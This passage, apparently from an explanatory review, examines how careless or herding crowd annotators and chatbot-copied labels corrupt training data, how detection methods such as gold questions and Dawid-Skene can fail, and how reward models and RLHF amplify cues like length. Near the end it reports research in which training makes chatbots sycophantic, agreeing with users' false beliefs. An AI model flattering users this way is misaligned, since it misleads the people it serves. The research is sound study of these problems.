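| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells people what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated careful and careless people better, as expected, since even someone who only skims can follow an instruction to pick a particular reply. But with 45 people in each group, the difference between 11 and 7 points could easily be chance. The experiment provides some evidence that gold questions can identify careful workers, but it had no group without gold questions, so it doesn't show that they make people more careful.

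In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels an expert would have to inspect to judge one annotator reliably. In their model, an annotator either considers a comparison carefully or picks at random, and the company wants to know, for example, whether they are careful every time or at most 80% of the time. On three of four preference datasets, this took roughly 100 to 500 labels, even for an ideal expert who knew exactly what share of people would prefer each reply. An annotator might produce only 1,000 labels a week, so the company would do better to have the experts label the data themselves.

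The number is high because many of the comparisons are close. Suppose a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 60% of comparisons. One who is careful 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will agree on 58%. If the agreement rate is the only evidence, the expert must inspect about 4,000 labels to tell these two apart with a 10% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If the careful annotator agreed 95% of the time, about 65 labels would be enough. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, the company needed far fewer inspections.

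This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' formula, which sets a condition that is easier to meet. A bonus for agreeing with the expert can make careful work worthwhile on average even if the company never finds out who was careful. But luck then plays a large part in what each person earns, which matters if annotators dislike risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a single check would be enough if annotators were risk-neutral.

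Both 2025 papers therefore assume that annotators dislike risk, and examine how quickly more checks bring the company closer to the ideal case in which it can observe their effort directly. Progress is slow with a bonus for passing a test, because annotators need less of a safety margin as the test becomes more accurate and can aim just above the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for *n* checks. If pay rises steadily with the score instead, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Going from 100 checks to 400 would reduce the loss to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

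### When checks stop working

A gold question motivates careful work only if workers can't recognise it. Suppose 20% of the pet photographs are gold, but workers can spot half of these. They will examine the ones they spot, but only about 11% of the remaining photographs are gold, too few to make careful work on them worthwhile. To bring that share back up to 20%, the requester would have to make a third of all the photographs gold.

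Workers can also identify gold questions by comparing the questions they were given. A requester might show an ordinary photograph to three workers but the same gold photograph to hundreds, so workers can spot the gold one by how often it recurs. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that a small set of gold questions leaves a project open to such attacks, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. Random spot checks avoid the problem if the requester selects the items after the workers have submitted their labels, because workers can't recognise or leak checks that haven't been chosen yet.

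Creating gold answers by majority vote is also risky. If three people examine each pet photograph independently and honestly, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and the requester can make up for the errors by checking 25% of labels instead of 20%. But if they went by the background, the gold answers will match the background rather than the pet. A careful worker will then fail half of the checks, while a herding worker will pass them all.

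Choosing gold questions with a reward model carries a similar risk, because the model was trained on earlier human labels. If those annotators favoured longer replies, the model may be most confident when one reply is much longer. In the Prolific experiment, "accuracy" also meant agreement with earlier human labels. On most of the six datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues examined, the model agreed with the existing label on more than 90% of the comparisons where it was most confident. This shows that the answers are predictable, but not necessarily that they are right. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's choices, which would help if the experts look out for questions that a shortcut would answer correctly, such as a photograph of a cat on a light background that a worker could label from the background alone.

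Experts can use shortcuts too. Suppose the evaluator labels a share *s* of the pet photographs by their background and the rest correctly. The advantage of careful work in a check then falls from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.80*s*. If *s* is 10%, the requester has to check 27% of labels. At 30%, every label needs a check, and above 37.5%, herding does better than careful work in a check. A tired teaching assistant who grades partly by length or neat handwriting could have the same effect. The four assistants who prepared the practice essays for the university course compared their grades in person and kept only the essays on which they reached consensus. Explaining a grade to colleagues probably makes it harder to rely on a shortcut, and the discussions also exposed ambiguities in the grading guide.

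Some questions have no correct answer to check against. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% the other, a gold answer based on the majority marks two in five honest annotators as wrong. Careful annotators would match the gold answer 60% of the time and those who toss a coin would match it 50% of the time, so the requester would have to check 60% of labels to make an effort of 0.06 worthwhile. Annotators would also have a reason to report what they think the evaluator prefers instead of their own opinion. Using only clear-cut comparisons as gold avoids these problems, but annotators who realise that the close ones never affect their pay have little reason to think about them.

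Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing such annotators some comparisons twice and counting how often they give the same answer. This requires no expert and doesn't penalise people with unusual tastes. The method catches annotators who answer at random, which is how the model represents carelessness. But an annotator who always chooses the longer reply will give the same answer both times and pass every check.

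## Can herding be detected in labels already collected?

A requester who has only the finished labels can start by measuring agreement, but the usual statistics can rate herding above honest work. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares how often two workers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

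Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if both workers kept using each label as often as they do now but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For two honest workers on the pet photographs, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

| Pair of workers | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Labels that are right |
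|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 50% | 0.36 | 80% |
| Both go by the background | 100% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Both always say "cat" | 100% | 100% | undefined | 50% |

Kappa does expose workers who always answer "cat", because the formula becomes 0/0. But workers who all choose their answer from the image's background get a perfect score. Honest workers score even lower when one label is rare. If 10% of comments are abusive and each worker labels 80% of comments correctly, their kappa is only 0.17.

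If half the workers on the pet-labelling project are honest and half go by the background, two random workers agree 67% of the time, almost the same as in a fully honest project. Honest workers agree with other workers 59% of the time, while those who go by the background do so 75% of the time, so a requester who dropped the workers with the lowest agreement would drop the honest ones. Comparing every pair of workers would reveal the two groups, but not which group had looked at the animals.

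### What the Dawid-Skene model does with herding

The Dawid-Skene model alternates between estimating the true answers from the workers' accuracy and estimating the workers' accuracy from those answers. It gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each label for each true answer. The model assumes that workers err independently once the true answer is fixed. If three workers who are each right 80% of the time all say "cat", each label multiplies the odds of a cat by four, so even odds become 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. But if all three chose "cat" because of the same background, and that background is unrelated to the true answer, their labels shouldn't change the odds at all.

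When every worker chooses labels by the background, the algorithm starts from a majority vote that matches the background exactly. Every worker always agrees with that vote, so the algorithm estimates that they are all perfectly accurate, and further rounds change nothing.

Even a minority can mislead it. Suppose the same five workers label a large number of pet photographs, and three are honest while two go by the background. The algorithm's accuracy estimates then change as follows:

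| Round | Each honest worker | Each worker who goes by the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 3 | 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 7 | 53% | 95% |
| Final | 50% | 100% |

A plain majority vote would have labelled 75% of these photographs correctly. The algorithm gets only 50% right because it takes the backgrounds as the true answers. The two workers who use the background always agree, and the model can fit that perfect agreement only by treating both as perfectly accurate. With two such workers, it would take at least seven honest ones for the animals to fit the labels better than the backgrounds do.

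The estimates can be far too high even without a shared cue. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* describes a test that used real labels of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers replaced some of these labels with random ones. Two popular methods, one of them a Dawid-Skene type of algorithm, then overestimated the accuracy of the merged labels by as much as 0.45, although accuracy could only range from 0.5 to 1.

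### Models that allow for shared mistakes

Honest workers' errors aren't fully independent either, because some items are harder than others. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) criticises the Dawid-Skene model for assuming that a worker is equally accurate on every item with the same true answer. Suppose half the photographs are easy and half are hard, and workers are right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but three workers will all be wrong on about 2.2% of the photographs, instead of the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent. The paper's method estimates each item's difficulty as well as each worker's skill.

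Another approach models the links between workers directly. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes enhanced Bayesian classifier combination (EBCC), which divides each true answer into subtypes. In the pet project, cats and dogs could each be divided by light or dark background. If two workers label dogs on light backgrounds "cat", the model can attribute their agreement to the subtype instead of counting it as two independent pieces of evidence for a cat.

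This should help when most workers are honest and a few share a bad habit. But the labels would fit equally well if light and dark were the main categories and cats and dogs the subtypes. Treating cats and dogs as the main categories requires a further assumption, such as that most workers are honest. If everyone herds, that assumption is false, and the labels can be identical to those from a project with honest workers.

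A requester can also look for one particular pattern of herding. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning* uses a warning score for workers who all give the same answer to everything:

score = average of log(estimated accuracy of each worker) + log(estimated share of the commonest answer).

The alarm goes off when the score reaches log((*M* + 1)/(*M* + 3)) for a batch of *M* items. With 100 items, that is −0.02, exactly the score of workers who all say "cat" every time. Workers who all go by the background score about −0.7, because the most common answer has a share of only about half, so they don't trigger the alarm. The threshold, applied strictly, would also miss a batch in which one worker said "dog" once. The requester could lower it, but that would cause more false alarms.

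### How many workers use a chatbot?

A chatbot can also be the cue that workers share, and early estimates of chatbot use were high. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30% and found that asking workers not to use the models, or making them harder to use, cut use by about half. The answers written with a model were of high quality but resembled each other. These figures may not apply to choosing between two labels, because summarising is an obvious job for a chatbot.

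Later studies found large differences between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants for either admitting to using a model or copying and pasting in ways that suggested it. They could not confirm who had really used one. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

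The flags concerned written answers, and people may not have used chatbots for the multiple-choice questions. Every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried could answer their reading-comprehension question, but only 67% of the flagged participants got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people pasted in chatbot text for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

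The most direct measurement of AI use comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. Although 68% of these people used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The rate showed no clear trend. About half of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, the type that labelling requires.

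The true rate could be higher, because more than three quarters of the 408 also used other chatbots, whose histories the study didn't include. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. Even with an average of 1%, a single project could have a serious problem, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were known to break a rule against using AI.

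None of these studies shows that workers use chatbots in order to match each other. Saving effort is motive enough.

### Looking for agreement that a chatbot can't explain

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find copied labels when there is no text to analyse. The requester has a language model label the items, groups them by the model's answer, and measures agreement between workers within each group.

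The score extends the correlated agreement mechanism, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For each pair of labels *h* and *l*, and each answer *k* that the requester's model gives, the software calculates

Δ<sub>*hlk*</sub> = *P*(*h*, *l* | *k*) − *P*(*h* | *k*)*P*(*l* | *k*).

This is that mechanism's Delta matrix, calculated separately for each group *k*. The scoring works as before, except that the items used to estimate chance agreement must come from the same group. The software averages across groups, weighting each by its size.

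Workers who exactly copy the answers of the requester's model score zero, as in the earlier correction for the backgrounds of pet photographs. Honest workers still agree with each other on comments that the model got wrong, so their scores stay positive.

In practice, a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose half the comments are toxic and honest workers are right 80% of the time. For each comment the chatbot has a usual answer, which is right 80% of the time, and it gives this answer in 90% of conversations. The workers who copy it and the requester all ask separately. The average scores are then:

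| Pair of workers | Ignoring the requester's model | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.14 | 0.05 |

If the requester ignores the model's answers, two workers who copy score much higher than two honest ones. Grouping the comments makes the honest pair score higher, although copied labels still score above zero. Without grouping, copying scores higher than honesty when more than 17% of workers copy. Grouping raises that threshold to 58%, above which the method would single out the honest workers. If the requester used this score to set pay, copying would also remain an equilibrium, because a lone honest worker would earn 0.05 when everyone else earned 0.12.

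### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, the stronger of which covers every way of combining honest work with a chatbot's answers, up to a small error. This guarantee requires the requester's model to account for nearly everything the workers' chatbot answers have in common with each other and with the truth, so after grouping, one worker's chatbot answer should reveal almost nothing about another's.

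The weaker guarantee covers only what Zhang and colleagues call "naive" strategies, such as always copying the chatbot, or examining some randomly chosen items and copying or guessing the rest. It holds if, within a group, two honest workers' answers have more in common than two chatbot answers do, and more than a chatbot answer and an honest one do.

More elaborate strategies can score higher than honest answers. A worker could read each comment, also ask a chatbot, and answer "toxic" if either judgement was "toxic". Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two people who combine their information in this way score higher than two honest ones. They consider such strategies too complicated to be common. But a worker who reads a comment and asks a chatbot only when unsure isn't following a naive strategy either, because the decision to copy depends on what they saw. This seems a natural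 way to use a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that 40% of assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that people ask about particular questions instead of handing over the whole task.

Both guarantees also assume that the requester wants careful human judgement, that the items are similar and independent, and that the rule for which labels should count as matching is known in advance. If the software has to learn that rule from the data, many copied labels could distort it. Zhang and colleagues prove that such distortions can't raise scores above those for honest work, but only when the stronger independence conditions hold exactly.

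### Tests with simulated cheaters

They tried the method on two sets of real human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers for each comment. The second contained 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot replies, each rated on a five-point scale by two ordinary Prolific workers and two experts. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral) each labelled the same items three times.

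The strong condition failed because, even when all the answers came from the same model, two of them were usually still related after the researchers grouped the items by a third. The invented chatbot example shows why this can happen. A single answer is an imperfect guide to the chatbot's usual answer, so grouping comments by it can leave something that the answers from two other conversations share. Asking the model many times and grouping the comments by how often it said "toxic" should reduce the problem. With enough repetitions, copied labels in the example would score close to zero.

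The weaker condition held in every case but one. For toxicity, two GPT-4 answers shared about half as much information within groups as two human answers did (0.10 against 0.20). The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons of replies, where its answers shared more than the human answers did (0.26 against 0.23).

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a language model on every item, up to another 20% answered at random, and up to another 20% usually gave the most common label. The researchers treated the remaining workers as honest, although some may not have been. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

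The results for the comparisons of chatbot replies depended on which model the cheaters copied:

| Model copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement that differs from the model | Dawid-Skene | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
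| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method was much better than the others when cheaters copied GPT-4. In the worst tenth of those trials, the other methods scored 0.45 or less, so they tended to rank cheaters above real workers, while the new method still scored up to 0.77. The other methods probably did badly because GPT-4's answers were more like people's than the other models' answers were, so they rated the copied answers as good work. When cheaters copied one of those other models, Dawid-Skene did as well as the new method or better. On toxicity, the new method was ahead whichever model the cheaters copied, but with GPT-4 it scored only slightly higher than correlated agreement (0.91 against 0.89).

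The biggest improvement came in the one case where even the weaker condition failed. Although two GPT-4 answers had more in common than two human ones, at most a fifth of the workers were copying GPT-4, so the software mostly compared a copied label with a human one, and those pairs had less in common than two human answers did. The test therefore shows that the method can find a minority of workers who copy everything, but not that it would work on a project where most people copied, or where many asked a chatbot only about the difficult items.

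The requester needs the model's answers for only some of the items. Half were enough for the score to do better than correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested, and a fifth were sometimes enough. The requester also needs a good idea of which model the workers are using, because another model may account for much less of what the copied answers share. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each worker's lowest result. If every cheater uses a different model, the copied labels have less in common, and older methods can find them.

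### What stronger models may change

All five models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may agree with people much more closely. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for texts from 14 published papers and found that language models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less. However, they labelled only 20 texts per paper, and the researchers had chosen half of those because language models disagreed about them.

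When the chatbot is more accurate, honest workers' labels add less to its answers. In the earlier example, two honest workers score 0.14 within groups. If the requester's model were right about 95% of comments instead of 74%, the same workers, working just as carefully, would score only 0.03. Chance alone typically shifts the agreement rate by about 0.03 for someone who has labelled 180 items, so the requester would need far more labels per worker to tell honest work from copying.

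Any agreement that remains after grouping could also come from shared mistakes. If most workers think friendly swearing is toxic and the model correctly labels it harmless, the workers will score well for agreeing with each other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger for models that greatly outperform people. A requester who only wants correct answers might then prefer the copied labels, but one who wants to know what people think would still need to detect the copying.

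### Checks from outside the labels

The most reliable way to find out whether workers looked at the animals is to have someone else label a sample of the photographs. Suppose an expert relabels 30 randomly chosen pet photographs, and the requester compares the expert's labels with the majority answer of three workers. If the workers were honest, there is a more than 99% chance that at least 22 labels will match. If everyone went by the background, the chance is less than 1%. This tests the dataset as a whole, so it takes much less work than testing every worker, but it won't identify which workers to drop.

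Relabelling a random sample is inefficient when the cue is often right. In the essay example, where length is right 75% of the time and careful readers 80%, the requester would need about 450 random essays to tell one type of worker from the other with a 10% chance of error either way. It is much quicker to use only long bad essays and short good ones. Careful readers should still label about 80% of these correctly, while workers who go by length will get them all wrong, so five are enough to tell the two apart. An expert would have to relabel about 20 random essays to find five.

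The same approach works when workers are suspected of copying a chatbot. The requester can count how often each worker gives the chatbot's answer on items where it differs from the expert's. A worker who does so nearly every time is probably copying, although an honest worker whose misunderstanding led to the same answers would look the same.

Test questions often lack this separation because requesters choose ones with obvious answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label interview quotations with a model's help, drew its four test questions from examples with very high agreement. In one, a speaker talks about encouraging their sons and daughter to vaccinate their children, and the label is "Family & Friends", so a worker who only scanned for words about relatives would get it right. The same shortcut could fail on another question, which mentions the speaker's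 daughter starting school a month after a $100 payment for being vaccinated, because the label is "Support Incentives".

Response times provide weaker evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed the use of language models. Of those 44, 64% mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues also found that ChatGPT use was more common in longer submissions. Speed checks may still catch a worker who clicks "harmless" without reading, but someone who copies each comment into a chatbot and waits for a reply can easily take as long as an honest reader.

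Records of what workers do on the page can help, if the requester arranged to collect them. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching between browser tabs was not enough to indicate chatbot use, because people leave a page for many reasons. Their better indicator combined copying text from the survey with pasting long passages back in. This indicator can miss chatbot use in labelling tasks, because a worker who only has to click "toxic" or "harmless" doesn't need to paste anything, and one who sends the chatbot a screenshot doesn't need to copy anything.

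## What does a model learn from labels like these?

If nobody detects the herding, the labels are used to train a model. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether different workers mislabel the same items.

### Why hiring more workers may not help

If five honest workers label each pet photograph, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

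Now suppose two of the five workers go by the background, which points to the right animal in half of the photographs. When the background is right, the majority is right if at least one of the three honest workers is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. When the background is wrong, all three honest workers have to be right, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 0.512. On average, the majority is right 75% of the time. If three of the five go by the background, they always outvote the honest workers, and accuracy falls to 50%.

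Workers who toss coins are also right half the time, but they do less harm because their errors partly cancel out. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| The workers who aren't honest | 5 workers | 25 workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | almost 100% |
| 40% toss separate coins | 82% | 98% |
| 40% go by the background | 75% | 70% |
| 60% toss separate coins | 73% | 90% |
| 60% go by the background | 50% | 50% |

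A larger crowd makes up for the coin tossers even when they outnumber the honest workers. It doesn't fix the labels when 60% of workers go by the background, and it makes them worse when 40% do. In the 40% case, the other 60% are honest and right 80% of the time, so on a photograph with a misleading background only 48% of labels are right on average (0.6 × 0.8). Five workers from this crowd sometimes reach the right answer by luck, but a very large number almost never do. A large crowd can overcome a misleading background only if more than 62.5% of its workers are honest.

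### What the model picks up

A model can be more accurate than its training labels if the errors are independent. Suppose it learns from one honest label per photograph, and pictures of cats are labelled "cat" four times out of five. With enough examples, the model learns to answer "cat" for all of them. It needs more examples because of the wrong labels, but they don't change what it eventually learns.

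If 40% of the labels come from workers who label by background, cats on light backgrounds are labelled "cat" 88% of the time, but cats on dark backgrounds only 48% of the time. A model that learned these proportions exactly would label every cat on a dark background a dog. It would sort all the photographs by background and be right half the time, although 68% of its training labels were right.

When workers always give the same answer, the model loses a category instead. Suppose again that 10% of comments are abusive. A majority vote of five honest workers finds 94% of the abusive ones. If two of the five always answer "harmless", the vote finds an abusive comment only when all three honest workers recognise it, which happens 51% of the time. Yet 94% of the labels are correct in both cases, because the constant "harmless" votes also prevent nearly all false alarms. With a third such worker,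 no comment is labelled abusive, just as when the whole crowd answers "harmless".

Testing the model should expose these faults, but developers often take the test labels from the same crowd. Suppose one model recognises every animal and another recognises only backgrounds. They would get the following scores:

| Model | Tested against the truth | Tested against honest labels | Tested against labels based on the background |
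|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises animals | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Recognises backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On a test set with honest labels, the better model scores lower than it should but still ranks first. With herded labels, a developer would choose the model that can't tell a cat from a dog, and a larger test set would only make them more confident in that choice.

### Methods that assume the errors are independent of the item

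Researchers have developed many methods for training models on labels that are sometimes wrong. The most widely used assumption, according to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), is that errors depend only on the true label:

*P*(*Ỹ* | *Y*, *X*) = *P*(*Ỹ* | *Y*),

where *X* is the item, *Y* its true label and *Ỹ* the label it received. Workers may then mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats, but every photograph of a cat is equally likely to have the wrong label. Workers who go by the background break this assumption, because they mislabel every cat on a dark background and no cat on a light one.

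One method that makes this assumption comes directly from peer prediction. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) adapts the correlated agreement mechanism, treating the model's predictions as one worker's reports and the noisy labels as another's. In the simplest form, a model's score is its rate of agreement with the labels minus the rate expected by chance. Liu and Guo prove that training with this score produces the best possible model, or close to it, even when the error rates are unknown. They state the assumption openly and also require that the error rates for the two labels add up to less than 1.

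On honest labels, a model that recognises animals scores 0.30 under this rule (0.80 − 0.50) and one that recognises backgrounds scores 0. If 40% of the labels follow the background, the scores are 0.18 and 0.20, so the method selects the wrong model. Liu and Guo also describe an older correction by Natarajan and colleagues (2013), which Liu and Chen used to compare workers with a classifier. The correction relies on the same assumption and also needs the error rates.

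Other methods allow for errors that depend on the item, usually called "instance-dependent" noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) lets error rates vary between items, but requires the rates for the two labels to add up to less than 1 for every item. This condition still holds when 40% of workers go by the background. On dark backgrounds, 52% of the labels for cats and 12% of those for dogs are then wrong, so the label "cat" is still evidence of a cat, and a method given these rates could correct for them. When every worker goes by the background, the rates are 100% and 0%, which add up to 1, and the labels give no information about which animal is in the picture.

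Estimating the rates for each item is hard. *InstanT* (2023) proves that it takes three informative labels per item, and labels that only repeat the background don't meet the paper's definition of informative.

Experiments confirm that the pattern of label errors affects training. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images and had a pool of classifiers label them. In one example, lowering the contrast hid a dog's fur and snout until it looked like a black cat. Two well-known methods for handling noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when simulated unreliable raters made a comparable number of errors. The labels came from software, so the experiment is evidence about training methods, not workers.

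Errors that depend on the item also tend to recur. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) generated errors ten times and found that item-dependent errors kept falling on the same items, while errors that depended only on the category were spread evenly. A requester who suspects a bad batch and orders a second one from similar workers may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

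### Shortcuts in older language datasets

Studies of real datasets provide good evidence that models learn annotators' shortcuts. Most of these studies show only that annotators shared a shortcut, not that paying annotators to agree caused it.

The best-known case involves SNLI, a dataset for testing whether software can tell if one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read a sentence, usually a photo caption, and wrote three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the worker's sentence alone, so it couldn't check whether that sentence followed from the original. It still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

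The workers had left clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call "annotation artifacts". Many wrote false sentences by adding a word like "nobody" or "no". They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a reason or purpose, which made those sentences longer. The word "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the captions described dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose example used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

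Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set according to whether their classifier had guessed correctly. The best of three leading systems was right on 93% of the sentences the classifier had guessed correctly and 73% of the rest. Its overall score of 87% therefore overstated how well it could reason about sentences. The researchers also found the artifacts difficult to remove, because if a developer deletes all the false sentences containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not false.

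These workers wrote the sentences instead of labelling existing ones, so each label could be correct even though the collection was skewed. They probably used the same tricks to save time. The case shows that people working separately can arrive at the same shortcuts and that models will learn them. The problem was common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that in six of ten such datasets, a model that saw only the second sentence did better than one that always gave the most common answer.

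Models also learn the habits of individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few workers wrote most of the examples. In the smallest, OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the questions. When Geva and colleagues tested a model on questions by five workers whose examples it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection. The drop was much smaller on the largest dataset, which had 380 annotators.

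Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test examples. This exposes the habits of particular workers, but not a cue that everyone uses. If all the workers on the pet project go by the background, a new group recruited in the same way will probably do so too, and the model will pass the test.

Replacing the workers with several chatbots may not give independent answers either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on sentences written by people, which suggests that the models share habits.

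### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model learns from preference data, people's choices between two replies, and gives each reply a score *r*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If people choose A over B 75% of the time, A's score should be about 1.1 higher, because ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1.

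The difference between independent and shared errors matters here too. Suppose careful annotators prefer a short, good reply to a long, poor one 75% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from people who choose at random, which is how Liu, Wang and colleagues model carelessness, the short reply wins 65% of the time. The reward model still scores it higher, though its lead shrinks to about 0.6. If that 40% always choose the longer reply instead, the short one wins only 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the long, poor reply higher.

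In practice, careless annotators' answers don't seem to be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent annotators' answers were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right.

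### How optimisation amplifies a cue

The developer next trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this step, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use for their analysis, the chance of reply *y* to prompt *x* becomes proportional to

π<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

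where π<sub>base</sub> is the original chatbot and β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores.

A slight preference in the labels can grow very large. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The reward model then scores long replies about 0.4 higher (ln 1.5), and training multiplies the odds of a long reply by 1.5 to the power of β. If half of the chatbot's replies were long to begin with, the share rises as follows:

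| β | Share of long replies |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

A developer can also leave the chatbot as it is, generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage for length can have the same effect as a large one. In the example, the highest-scoring of four replies would be long 94% of the time.

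Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with e^(β*r*) among the original chatbot's replies. They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For questions in which the user stated a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

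They suggest that annotators may prefer replies that seem supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Either could produce the bias even if annotators weren't paid for matching. Annotators who did want to match could still use agreement with the user as an easy cue.

### Length, lists and confident answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several surface features from preference data into reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, when only one of the two replies used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

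They then rewrote replies to add one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and had people and reward models choose between the versions. Across the five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), people were slightly less likely overall to choose a version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

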